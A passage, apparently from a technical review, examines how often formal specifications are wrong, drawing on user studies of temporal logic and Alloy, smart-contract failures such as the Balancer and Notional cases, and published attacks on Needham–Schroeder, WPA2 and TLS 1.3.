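These are shares of violations, not of rules. The iterator rule and two rules about closing output streams account for about half of the 530 false alarms. The two stream rules are not exactly wrong, since they catch pointless but harmless calls, and whether to forbid those is a matter of taste. Without all three rules, the false alarm rate would still be about 72%. Of the 42 handwritten rules whose violations the researchers examined, 41 produced at least one false alarm and 31 never found a bug. But 119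 of the 182 rules were never broken, so the experiment did not test whether they are too strong.

The false alarm rate also depends on the code being checked. If programmers rarely make the mistake that a rule guards against, most of the rule's alarms will be legitimate exceptions, even if such exceptions are few. All of the projects had passed their own tests, which would have removed many real bugs. The rules were still useful in places. The researchers reported 95 bugs, and developers had fixed 74 of them by publication.

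An earlier experiment counted errors in both code and its specifications. Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, studied 21 classes from the Eiffel programming language's standard library, which had been in use for more than 20 years. Eiffel programmers write preconditions, postconditions and invariants as part of the code, and a testing tool can check them on millions of random inputs. The tool found 75 distinct faults. In 15 of them (20%), the code was right and the condition was wrong. The classes contain 1,796 conditions, so if each of these 15 faults came from a different one, fewer than 1% of the conditions were wrong in this way.

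Polikarpova and colleagues then wrote much more complete postconditions and invariants for the same code and repeated the tests. The number of real bugs found rose from 48 to 103, excluding a few they could not trace to their source. Tests against the original conditions could not have detected 62 of the 103. One of those 62 was in a routine that inserts one list into another at a chosen position. The original postcondition required the right total length and an unchanged position, but did not mention the order of the elements. Inserting "un" before the first letter of "fold" produced "funold".

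## Experiments on how well people read and write formal specifications

People can find a specification's errors by reading it only if they understand it. Several research groups have tested how well students, researchers and engineers read, write or judge short specifications. These groups set the questions and know the right answers, so they can calculate an error rate directly, whereas auditors have to argue about what a specification's writers intended.

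### A formula that people often get wrong

Many of these experiments use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a system changes over an endless sequence of states. Its operators include G ("at every moment"), F ("now or at some later moment"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). The formula p U q means that q holds now or later and that p holds in every state before then. A formula with none of these operators applies only to the first state.

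Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people to write a formula for a red light that is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. One wrong answer was

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

The people who write this mean that the light comes on once and stays off afterwards. But consider this sequence:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | off | on | off | on | off |

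The light is on in two states, yet the formula holds. F needs only one suitable state, and state 4 is suitable because the light is on then and never again. What the formula actually requires is that the light comes on at least once and eventually goes off for good, so it is too weak. A correct version is

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red),

which also requires the light to be off in every state before the chosen one. State 4 then fails because of state 2, and state 2 fails because of state 4.

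Some people mistakenly read F as "the first time that". Twelve of 57 students in one survey made this mistake, as did three of 11 in another and two formal methods researchers. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

### Error rates for students and researchers

The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic. In the first of four surveys, 90 students at an American university wrote questions for one another, and the researchers reused the ones that exposed the most confusion. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed five more groups for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Three of these groups, including the attendees of a research symposium, also answered questions about a variant of LTL for finite sequences.

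| Group | People | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| First study: logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| First study: researchers | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Follow-up: British students, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Follow-up: British students, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Follow-up: symposium attendees | 24 | 20% | 34% |
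| Follow-up: engineering students before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Follow-up: engineering students after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes writing than reading. In the first study, the researchers did better than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. The symposium attendees did worse than the British students, who had just studied both logics. But the attendees answered a random selection of the questions, many of them working in a 15-minute slot, so the scores don't show that the students understood more. The results suggest that recent practice and enough time matter a lot, even for specialists.

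Some of the wrong answers were defensible. When a question said that a blue light "will turn on", the researchers meant that it would be on now or later, but some students' formulas required it to change from off to on. Of the wrong formulas from the 2021 group, 18 were correct under a reading that the researchers had not intended. Without them, the group's error rate falls from 47% to about 41%.

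The most common mistake in writing was to mishandle G, usually by leaving it out, so that a rule meant for every state applied only to one. U caused the most trouble in reading. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of believing that p U q can hold even if q never happens. Others thought that p has to stop when q starts. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) present a tutoring program based on these findings, and their slides show this second misreading next to the correct reading.

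The design of a language can also encourage errors. The 2021 students used Electrum, an extension of the specification language Alloy, in which the word "after" stood for X. Some wrote "red after (not red)", as one would in English. Electrum treated the gap between "red" and "after" as an "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The Alloy board has since agreed to make such formulas produce an error message.

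Even a correct formula can change its meaning in a new setting. In ordinary LTL,

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

means that whenever the light is on, it goes off in the next state and comes on again in the one after. If the sequence has an end, the last time the light is on can't be followed by another, so the formula holds only if the light never comes on at all. Seven answers in the follow-up missed this and described the rule as if a light could satisfy it. An engineer who moved the formula from one logic to the other would have a property that can only pass vacuously.

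### Judging whether a specification is safe

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, set a task closer to a safety review. They used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and time windows to LTL. For example, G[470,491] (z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, with a specification for the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

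The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would average 33%. But half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could have expected about 50%.

Participants did lean towards that answer, so they were usually right about the valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the specification permits. They found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed answers from *Little Tricky Logic*. This is the worse way for a reviewer to err, because a specification that permits a disaster usually permits plenty of harmless behaviour too.

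Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the specification as a decision tree significantly improved the scores, although participants preferred the English version. Unfamiliar notation is therefore probably not the whole problem.

The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28). They were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and just as much as when they were right. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A sample of 13 could miss a modest difference, but these results don't support relying on an expert's confidence that a specification is right.

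Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described specifications in temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors. Hurley and colleagues followed up in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024) by trying active learning, with and without feedback. The average score was 65%, higher than in the earlier study. The training doesn't explain the difference, because participants who had neither active learning nor feedback did about as well as the rest.

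Older studies of Z, another specification language, had similar results. As Siu and colleagues summarise them, Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real objects. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

### Student attempts in Alloy

The largest collection of wrong specifications comes from Alloy4Fun, a teaching website introduced in *Sharing and Learning Alloy on the Web* (2019). Students try to express an English requirement in Alloy. The site compares each attempt with the teacher's hidden solution and, if the two differ, shows a case where they disagree. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), Jovanovic and Sullivan analysed 93,283 submissions to 183 exercises.

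| Submission | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23,694 | 25% |
| Too weak | 12,459 | 13% |
| Too strong | 8,097 | 9% |
| Too weak in some cases and too strong in others | 21,715 | 23% |
| Did not compile | 27,318 | 29% |

Of the submissions that compiled, 64% were wrong. This overstates how often students fail, because a student who succeeds on the tenth try contributes nine failures. If each student's work on an exercise is counted once, 31% were right the first time and 67% were right eventually. The 67% figure depends on checking against a hidden correct solution, which a working engineer does not have. The 31% figure may be too low, because it counts typing errors as failures even though any tool would catch them.

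These submissions also show what mistakes specifications contain before proof attempts have removed any. About 81% of the wrong submissions that compiled permitted something unwanted, and about 71% forbade something wanted. These rates are much closer than they seem to be in finished systems, which fits the idea that failed proofs remove many of the specifications that are too strong.

One wrong operator can make a specification both too weak and too strong. In one exercise, students had to state that components built of dangerous parts are also dangerous. Twenty students wrote that a component is dangerous if its parts are "in" the set of dangerous things, which means all of its parts. The condition should have been that at least one part is dangerous. Their specification is too weak because it allows a component with one dangerous part and one safe part not to be dangerous. It is also too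 strong because a component with no parts satisfies the condition trivially and so has to be dangerous. Choosing the wrong operator was the most common mistake among the wrong answers that students submitted repeatedly.

Students often made the same mistakes. The 12,459 submissions whose only error was being too weak had just 1,225 different meanings, although some of the repetition comes from students who resubmitted the same idea. Two people who independently write equivalent specifications may therefore share a misunderstanding.

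Errors in a formal specification sometimes come from the English requirement it is based on. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) counts the different incorrect formalizations of each requirement in four Alloy4Fun exercises and treats a high count as a possible sign that the requirement is complex or ambiguous. The requirement with the highest count was "A professor cannot teach colleagues", which leaves open who counts as a colleague.

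### Engineers at Bosch

Few studies involve people who write specifications for products. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, all with some knowledge of formal methods, about inconsistent specifications. These inconsistencies can arise when engineers divide a system requirement into component requirements that together don't satisfy it.

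Finding such inconsistencies was "hard" for 51% of the engineers, and 73% rated it at least slightly hard. These ratings don't measure how often engineers get it wrong. The engineers were more divided on the notation itself, which 44% found hard to some degree and 34% found easy. Of the 11 self-rated experts, five found the notation hard and three found it easy. One of these experts, a safety engineer, said of temporal formulas that "often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

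A second part of the study did measure performance. Kaleeswaran and colleagues gave 13 engineers a model checker's output for a simple airbag system and asked which specifications were inconsistent. Four answered correctly, one was partly right, four were wrong and four gave no opinion. The engineers then worked on a more complex steering system, this time with a written explanation of the fault. Nine were fully correct and four were partly correct.

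The improvement is encouraging because the second system was harder, but there was no control group, so practice on the first system may explain it. All 13 engineers said the explanations made them more confident in their understanding, including the four who had found only some of the inconsistent specifications.

### From short exercises to specifications in use

Participants in these experiments had minutes for each question, whereas a team may work on a specification for months. Greenman and colleagues' participants also had no system to check their formulas against. A model checker would have caught some of their mistakes, but it would have caught a missing G less reliably, because leaving out G usually makes a formula easier to satisfy. Greenman and colleagues add that a model checker reports nothing if the system and the formula contain the same mistake.

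Review by several people should also help, but how much depends on whether they misunderstand the same things. Suppose a team writes 100 formulas and gets 28 wrong, which was the researchers' error rate in the first LTL study. A reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 14. A second reviewer who independently catches half of those leaves 7, but one who misses the same errors as the first still leaves 14. The Alloy submissions suggest that reviewers are likely to share some misunderstandings. The capture-the-flag results suggest that an untrained reviewer may catch fewer than half of the errors.

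Other differences make real work harder than the exercises. The LTL surveys described a panel with three lights or a locomotive with three features, and the specifications in the capture-the-flag study had at most 49 symbols. Within that narrow range, Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity. But the Bosch engineers repeatedly named size and complexity as the main difficulty. One pointed out that a conflict between x < 10 and x > 20 is easy to see, but hard to find if one condition uses y instead and a distant part of the specification links y to x.

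The error rates therefore do not transfer to finished specifications, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low for first drafts. The kinds of mistake probably transfer better, since experts made many of the same ones as students. But participants could not make one important kind of mistake, leaving out a requirement, because each exercise begins with an English sentence that somebody else has chosen.

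## Case reports from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone sends it a transaction. Many smart contracts hold or lend money. Their code is usually public and thefts are hard to reverse, so strangers have the means and motive to find errors that a specification's writers missed.

The three cases below involve Certora, a company whose prover checks rules about a contract. The prover either confirms that a rule holds for every possible transaction or produces a counterexample.

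### Balancer v2

Balancer is an exchange where people swap tokens through shared pools. Those who supply a pool's tokens receive shares in it, which are also tokens. In 2022 Certora reviewed the stable pools of Balancer v2, which hold tokens that trade at a nearly fixed or known rate. According to its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Certora proved that users' shares never add up to more than the total supply, and that nobody can create shares without a matching increase in the pool's assets.

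On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer v2 pools on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the security company OpenZeppelin, put the total above $120 million, including losses at exchanges that had copied Balancer's code.

The attackers exploited a rounding error. Before pricing a swap, a pool multiplies each amount by an exchange rate to convert it to a common unit. The contract calculates in whole numbers, so it has to round the result. When a trader asks to take out an exact amount, the pool should round that amount up, so that it never charges too little. Balancer's code rounded it down. With an exchange rate of about 1.0581, the effect is as follows:

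| Units taken out | Converted value | After rounding down | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

The pool never loses as much as one unit, and many tokens divide into 10¹⁸ units, so the error is normally negligible. The attackers had to nearly empty the pools before it mattered. Balancer let a trader make many swaps in a batch and settle only at the end, and the affected pools also accepted their own shares in swaps. The attackers could therefore borrow shares within a batch and swap them for the pool's tokens until very little was left.

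They then repeated a cycle of three swaps. The first left the pool with a balance at which rounding would do the most damage, often 18 units. The second took out 17 of those units at too low a price, and the third restored the balances so the cycle could start again. Each cycle reduced the value of the pool's shares, so the attackers could repay their borrowed shares at lower cost and keep the difference.

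A small example shows why Certora's proofs did not rule this out. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and assets worth 1,000, so each share is worth 10. A trader takes out assets worth 17.99 and pays 17. The pool now has assets worth 999.01, and each share is worth 9.9901. There are still 100 shares and nobody has created any, so both properties proved in 2022 still hold.

After the attack, Certora named two properties that would have caught the error. The first is that swapping a token for another and back again never yields more than the original amount. If f(a) is what a trader receives for an amount a, and g(b) is what the trader then receives for swapping b back, this requires

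g(f(a)) ≤ a.

The second is that no operation reduces the value of a share. With W for the value of the pool's assets, N for the number of shares, and W′ and N′ for the same quantities after the operation, this requires

W′/N′ ≥ W/N.

The example violates the second property, because 9.9901 is less than 10.

Both properties look obvious in hindsight, and Certora says it routinely proves similar ones for other exchanges and lending platforms. But Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the industry did not consider rounding a significant risk, and the largest thefts of that year had other causes. The 2022 specification may have reflected the attacks people were worried about at the time.

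Adding the right property might not have been enough either. Certora had replaced some of the pool's mathematical functions with simpler versions to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. For Balancer v3, which did not have the flaw, Certora proved the round-trip property only for a simplified pool, because the full contract was too complex for the prover.

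Other reviewers had come close to finding the problem. Balancer's developers had written in a comment that the rounding should have little effect, and that there would be no error unless someone replaced the function that supplies the multiplier. In September 2021 they added a type of pool that did replace it, to include exchange rates. The code's safety depended on the assumption in the comment, but no tool could report that it had become false. OpenZeppelin's audits covered only pools without this change. Trail of Bits reported a related rounding problem in October 2021 but could not determine how serious it was. It reviewed the vulnerable type of pool in 2022, but that review did not cover the library containing the mathematics.

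### Notional's double-counting bug

Notional is a platform for borrowing and lending at fixed interest rates. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* describes a bug that an outside researcher reported in January 2022. Notional's contract kept track of borrowers' collateral in two places. Each account had a list of active currencies and could also have one special currency, meant mainly for professional traders. The contract added up both, so no currency should have been in both.

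An attacker could make ETH the special currency and deposit 100 DAI, which would put DAI on the list. The attacker could then make DAI the special currency. The code did not remove DAI from the list, so the contract would count the deposit twice, as 200 DAI of collateral. On a private copy of the blockchain, the researcher showed that an attacker could have taken all 26.2 million DAI in one of Notional's markets.

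Nobody lost any money. Notional disabled the function within an hour and paid the researcher $1 million plus 100,000 of its own tokens. Three firms had already audited the code. According to Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report*, a formal check designed to detect this vulnerability did not work because of human error.

Goldweber and colleagues describe part of Notional's specification as vacuous. They cite an analysis by Uri Kirstein of Certora that has the phrase "a tautological invariant" in its title. A tautology is a statement that is always true, such as "x is less than 2 or at least 2". Notional's verifiers had thought of the property they needed but wrote a formula that did not express it, whereas Balancer's specification lacked the necessary property.

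### Checking a rule with "assert false"

Certora's prover can automatically check for vacuous rules. A rule typically consists of some conditions, one or more calls to the contract, and assertions about the result. Certora's *Common Pitfalls* describes a check that tries to prove each rule twice, first as written and then with all its assertions replaced by a single "assert false" at the end. That assertion always fails when reached, so the second proof should fail if any run gets to the end of the rule. If the proof succeeds, no run gets that far, and the original assertions were never tested. The vacuity checks for hardware similarly replace part of a property and repeat the proof.

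Suppose that f is a function that correctly returns 2 for every input above 2.

| Conditions | Assertion | Original rule | With "assert false" | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 2 and x < 1 | f(x) = 2 | Passes | Passes | Flagged, because no x meets the conditions |
| x > 2 | f(x) = 2 | Passes | Fails | Not flagged, correctly |
| None | x < 2 or x ≥ 2 | Passes | Fails | Not flagged, although the assertion is a tautology |

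Contradictory conditions are often harder to spot than those in the first row. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a rule that deposits money, transfers it using the same transaction details, and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. The deposit requires an attached payment, but the transfer fails if there is one, so no run completes both steps.

If Notional's invariant was a tautology, as Kirstein's title suggests, the last row of the table applies, and the "assert false" check would probably not have exposed it. Certora's tool has a separate check for tautologies, which tests whether an invariant holds in every conceivable state, including states the contract can never reach. An invariant that holds in all of these states is true regardless of what the contract does.

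In current versions of the tool, both of these are basic sanity checks, and no sanity checks run unless an engineer requests them. Further checks, including one for tautologies in individual assertions, run only in an advanced mode, which also flags some correct rules. Like the vacuity checks for hardware, these checks cannot reveal a missing property, so they would not have exposed the gap in Balancer's specification. Certora's *Checking Specifications* recommends mutation testing for measuring coverage. Goldweber and colleagues report that the Notional bug led Certora to investigate that technique.

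A vacuous pass can also come from a specification that another team wrote. In *The Move Prover*, the security company CertiK describes verifying a contract that creates a new coin on the Aptos blockchain and gives the coin's owner permission to issue more. The proof succeeded. As a check, the engineers changed the code to destroy the permission instead, and the proof still succeeded. They could even prove the postcondition "false".

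The contract called a function from Aptos's library that looks up an address. At the time, the prover could not express the function's real result, so the library's specification stated that the address was always 0. The contract required the address to be 0x1234, so the prover treated the contract as always aborting, and code that always aborts satisfies any postcondition. CertiK removed the false statement, allowing the function to return any address, and the contract then verified properly. As with the limits on the attacker in QBFT, a false assumption about the environment had undermined the proof. The prover's option for detecting contradictory assumptions caught this one only after the engineers turned on a second option, which treats a function that always aborts as a contradiction.

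### The "fundamental equation" of DAI

DAI is a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a steady price. People create it by borrowing it against collateral, and about $6.5 billion of it was in circulation in May 2022. *When Invariants Aren't*, by Barry and Kirstein, describes an equation that MakerDAO, the organisation that manages DAI, had relied on since at least 2018: the total amount of DAI should equal the borrowers' debts plus any debt that has no collateral behind it. Some people at MakerDAO, where Barry worked, believed the equation was mathematically provable.

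The contract does not update every loan as fees build up. For each type of collateral i, it stores a fee multiplier rᵢ and a total Aᵢ of debts divided by that multiplier. If the fee is 5% a year, the multiplier after two years is 1.05² = 1.1025, and a person who then borrows 110.25 DAI adds 100 to Aᵢ. With D for the total amount of DAI and V for the debt without collateral, the equation is

D = V + Σᵢ Aᵢrᵢ.

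In 2022 Certora's prover found that this can fail. The failure involves the contract's "fold" function, which changes the multiplier for a type of collateral, and its "init" function, which sets up a new type with a multiplier of 1. To make sure that the type is new, init checks that the multiplier is 0. Suppose there is one type of collateral and V is 0.

| Step | A | r | Borrowers' debts (A × r) | Total DAI (D) |
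|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user has borrowed 100 DAI | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Fold lowers the multiplier to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Init sets the multiplier to 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Fold adjusts the total amount of DAI to match, so the equation still holds after the second step. But init then processes the existing collateral type as if it were new, which restores the debts without restoring the DAI.

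The prover found only the last step because, like Reid's solver for the Arm specification, it checks one step at a time, starting from any state in which the invariant holds, even one that the contract could never reach. The counterexample started with a multiplier of 0 and a positive A, so MakerDAO's engineers had to work out whether the contract could reach that state. They knew the contract well and soon realized that fold could produce it.

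The error put no funds at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance process and trusted contracts can call the two functions. If someone carried out the sequence, borrowers would owe more DAI than existed, which could push up the price of DAI and make the loans hard to repay. Governance could already do worse damage in other ways, and a delay on its actions gives users time to withdraw. MakerDAO planned to correct the code in future deployments on other blockchains.

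Unlike Notional's specification, the equation expressed what MakerDAO wanted. The mistake was to believe that the code satisfied it. An earlier formal verification had proved what individual functions do, but the equation concerns the contract as a whole. When the engineers wrote it as a formal invariant, the proof failed and they had to find out why.

Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) argues that fuzzing produces similar results to formal verification and takes much less skill and time. But a fuzzer also needs a property to test, so fuzzing Balancer's pools against only the two properties that Certora proved in 2022 would presumably have missed the rounding error too.

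### Invariants that would have stopped real attacks

*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether adding an invariant to a contract's code could have prevented past thefts. The contract would check the invariant during each transaction and cancel any transaction that broke it. The researchers worked from a public collection that includes reconstructions of 359 attacks on Ethereum. For each attack they studied, two researchers independently wrote an invariant, with a limit of eight hours per attack.

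In one attack, from 2018, the contract let a user pay the same amount to several people. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients to check that the sender could afford it. The attacker entered two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵. The product, 2²⁵⁶, is one more than the largest number that the contract can store, so the result wrapped around to 0 and the payment went through. With n recipients, the invariant

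amount ≤ (2²⁵⁶ − 1)/n

would have stopped it.

Bobadilla and colleagues wrote 28 invariants and repeated the original attacks against the altered contracts. All 28 attacks failed, because the collection includes only attacks for which they found a working invariant. They found none for 25 others, which they attribute to the time limit and their limited knowledge of the contracts. If these were all the attacks they tried to prevent, they succeeded in 28 of 53 cases (53%), even though they knew how each attack worked.

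They also reran 108,637 earlier transactions to see whether the invariants would have interfered with normal use. The altered contracts behaved the same in 98.3% of cases, but two contracts account for 93% of the transactions, so the average mostly reflects those two. Six of the 28 had no earlier transactions to test, and five of the remaining 22 (23%) had invariants that were too strong. For example, one invariant allowed only a contract's governance to call one function, which blocked 88 routine calls from a legitimate automated account. The five invariants account for 969 of the 1,526 transactions whose outcome changed. Most of the rest were earlier attacks or uses the contract's designers had not intended.

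The researchers then tested three programs that generate invariants. InvCon and InvCon+ infer them from a contract's past transactions, while FLAMES uses a language model trained on checks from existing contracts.

| Tool | Contracts with an invariant for the vulnerable function | Matches with the researchers' invariant |
|---|---|---|
| InvCon | 13 of 28 | 0 |
| InvCon+ | 24 of 28 | 0 |
| FLAMES | 28 of 28 | 2 |

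Together the tools recovered only 2 of the 28. This may understate the tools' usefulness, because Bobadilla and colleagues counted only matches to the invariants they had written and did not test whether different ones would also have stopped the attacks. But one of the two matched invariants was too strong. It rejected prices more than 10% from a reference value, which would have blocked legitimate requests during ordinary price swings.

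### Why these cases give no error rate

Bobadilla and colleagues do not record how many of the attacked contracts had a formal proof, and there appears to be no published count of formally verified contracts that were exploited. To show how often verified contracts fail, such a count would need to be compared with the total number in use. Suppose that 2 of the 359 attacks on Ethereum had involved verified contracts. If 20 verified contracts were in use, 10% of them would have been attacked, but if 2,000 were in use, only 0.1% would have been.

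A fair comparison of verified and unverified contracts would require more information, because it would have to account for how much money was at stake and how long each contract was in use. Owners probably reserve verification for contracts that hold a lot of money, and those contracts attract more attackers.

It would also need a definition of "verified". Certora had proved two properties of Balancer's stable pools, but neither concerned rounding. Notional had a check for the right property, but the check did not work. Both contracts count as verified if any completed proof is enough, but neither does if the proof must be valid and about the feature that the attacker exploited.

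Case reports also over-represent errors with serious consequences. Gaps like those in Diem's specifications, where the code was correct, do not lead to thefts. Even when the code is wrong, attackers have little reason to exploit an error that earns them nothing, and the DAI error became public only because MakerDAO and Certora chose to describe it. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list verified contracts in advance, record which properties had been proved for each, and follow all of them, including those that nobody attacked.

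## Case reports from network and security protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, such as those that let a laptop join a wireless network. Proofs about protocols usually cover a simplified version of the messages, called an abstraction. They also rely on an attacker model, which states what an attacker can do. Several well-known protocols failed after someone published a proof about them. The fault could lie in the abstraction, the attacker model or the property the analysts chose to prove.

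### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users of a network confirm each other's identity. Every user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message for that user, and a secret key that decrypts it. Four of the protocol's seven messages fetch public keys from a server. In the other three, users A and B exchange random numbers x and y, which they choose afresh for each session. Writing {m}ᴮ for a message m that only B can decrypt, the exchange is:

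1. A sends {x, A}ᴮ to B.
2. B sends {x, y}ᴬ to A.
3. A sends {y}ᴮ to B.

Only B can decrypt the first message, so when x comes back, A concludes that B is at the other end. Only A can decrypt the second message, so when y comes back, B concludes the same about A.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, analysed the protocol with formal rules for what each party is entitled to believe. They found that A and B could be tricked into using old public keys, but otherwise concluded that x and y would be secrets shared by A and B. Their analysis allowed for hostile intruders but did not attempt to cover "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", where a principal is a person, computer or service taking part.

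*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) considers an intruder, I, who is also a legitimate user. The attack begins when another user, A, chooses to contact I.

| Step | Sender and receiver | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to I | {x, A}ᴵ | I learns x |
| 2 | I to B, posing as A | {x, A}ᴮ | B thinks A wants a session |
| 3 | B to A, intercepted by I | {x, y}ᴬ | I cannot read this |
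| 4 | I to A | {x, y}ᴬ | A takes this for I's reply |
| 5 | A to I | {y}ᴵ | I learns y |
| 6 | I to B, posing as A | {y}ᴮ | B accepts the session as A's |

A has followed the rules and has never contacted B, but the intruder I now knows both secrets without having broken any encryption. If B is a bank, the intruder can pose as A and order a transfer from A's account.

The attacker model was too weak, as in QBFT, because it left out users who cheat. The abstraction also hid the problem. Before applying their rules, Burrows and colleagues replaced each message with its intended meaning. The second message became a statement that y is a secret shared by A and B, whereas the real message contains two numbers and no names. If A had received the rewritten version in step 4, A would have noticed that it named B instead of I. Lowe's correction adds the missing name, so that B sends {B, x, y}ᴬ.

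Lowe later reproduced the attack with a model checker in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. The protocol failed to ensure that B accepts a session with A only if A has started one with B. The corresponding property for A held, so A could not be deceived about B in the same way. Lowe calls the 1989 proof incorrect, which is a little harsh, since Burrows and colleagues had said they were studying the beliefs of trustworthy parties. But a reader could easily have taken their conclusion as a guarantee for an ordinary network.

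The model checker found no attack on the corrected protocol when A and B could each take part in only one session. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would also have appeared in this small one. He listed the proof's assumptions, including that an intruder cannot split an encrypted message into usable parts. Some encryption methods allow such splitting, and Lowe states that his proof is not valid for them.

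### Reinstalled keys in WPA2

WPA2 is a security protocol for wireless networks. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) points out that two of WPA2's main parts had been proved secure. One proof showed that the "handshake" between a device and an access point produces a secret key, and another covered the encryption that uses the key. Vanhoef and Frank Piessens still found a way to decrypt messages sent over WPA2 networks.

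*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes how the attack works. After the third of the handshake's four messages, the device installs the key, sets a packet counter to 0 and sends the fourth message as confirmation. It then encrypts each packet with the key and the current value of the counter, which goes up with each packet. If the confirmation does not arrive, the access point sends the third message again.

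An attacker between the device and the access point can block the confirmation. When the access point repeats the third message, the device reinstalls the same key, resets its counter to 0, and encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

The danger is easiest to see with encryption that combines a message m with a string of bits s, computed from the key and the counter. The encrypted message is

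c = m ⊕ s,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the device encrypts two messages with the same s, then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

because the two copies of s cancel. Suppose that the attacker sees c₁ = 1101 and c₂ = 0111 and can guess that m₁ = 0110. Then m₂ is 1101 ⊕ 0111 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. The attacker has read the second message without learning the key.

The earlier result about the handshake still held because the key stayed secret. But secure encryption also required that no counter value be used twice with the same key, and no one had proved that the handshake ensured this. Each proof left out the part of WPA2 where the other proof's assumptions could fail.

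In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to attacks on WPA2, but gave only informal arguments that the countermeasures would work. The IEEE, which publishes the wireless standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to show the attacks. It included repeated messages, key renewal and a power-saving "sleep" mode that can help an attacker.

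Cremers and colleagues also had to change the traditional assumption in protocol models that encryption is perfect, meaning that nobody can read a message without the key. Under that assumption, an attacker gains nothing from a repeated counter value, so messages could appear secret even in a model that included key reinstallation. Cremers and colleagues let their attacker exploit the repetition. Their model was open to the attacks when the countermeasures were removed. They then proved that certain countermeasures are enough to protect the keys and the handshake in the model.

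### A TLS client that talks to itself

In the TLS 1.3 encryption protocol, computers normally prove their identity with certificates, but two computers that already share a secret key can use the key instead. Drucker and Gueron showed in *Selfie* (2019) that this option can fail when one computer acts as both client and server.

Suppose A and B share a key and A's client tries to connect to B. An attacker redirects the client's messages to A's own server. That server has the right key, so its replies pass every check and A's client accepts it as B. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS.

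Several groups had published security proofs while TLS 1.3 was being designed. *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), a blog post by Kobeissi, explains how two models that he had co-written missed the attack. If p is the party at the other end of A's connection, A needs to know that

p = B.

One model, which treated encryption as perfect, in effect required only that

p ∈ {A, B}.

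This property was too weak, because it counted a connection from A to itself as correct. The other model represented encryption in more detail but assumed that each key belonged to one client and one server, so a computer could not use the same key in both roles. The TLS standard had no such rule, and Kobeissi writes that the model had inadvertently included a defence that the real protocol lacked.

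Thirty years earlier, Burrows and colleagues had stated a related assumption in their logic, that every party recognises and ignores its own messages. They called this assumption realistic. In Selfie, A's server cannot detect that the messages come from A's own client.

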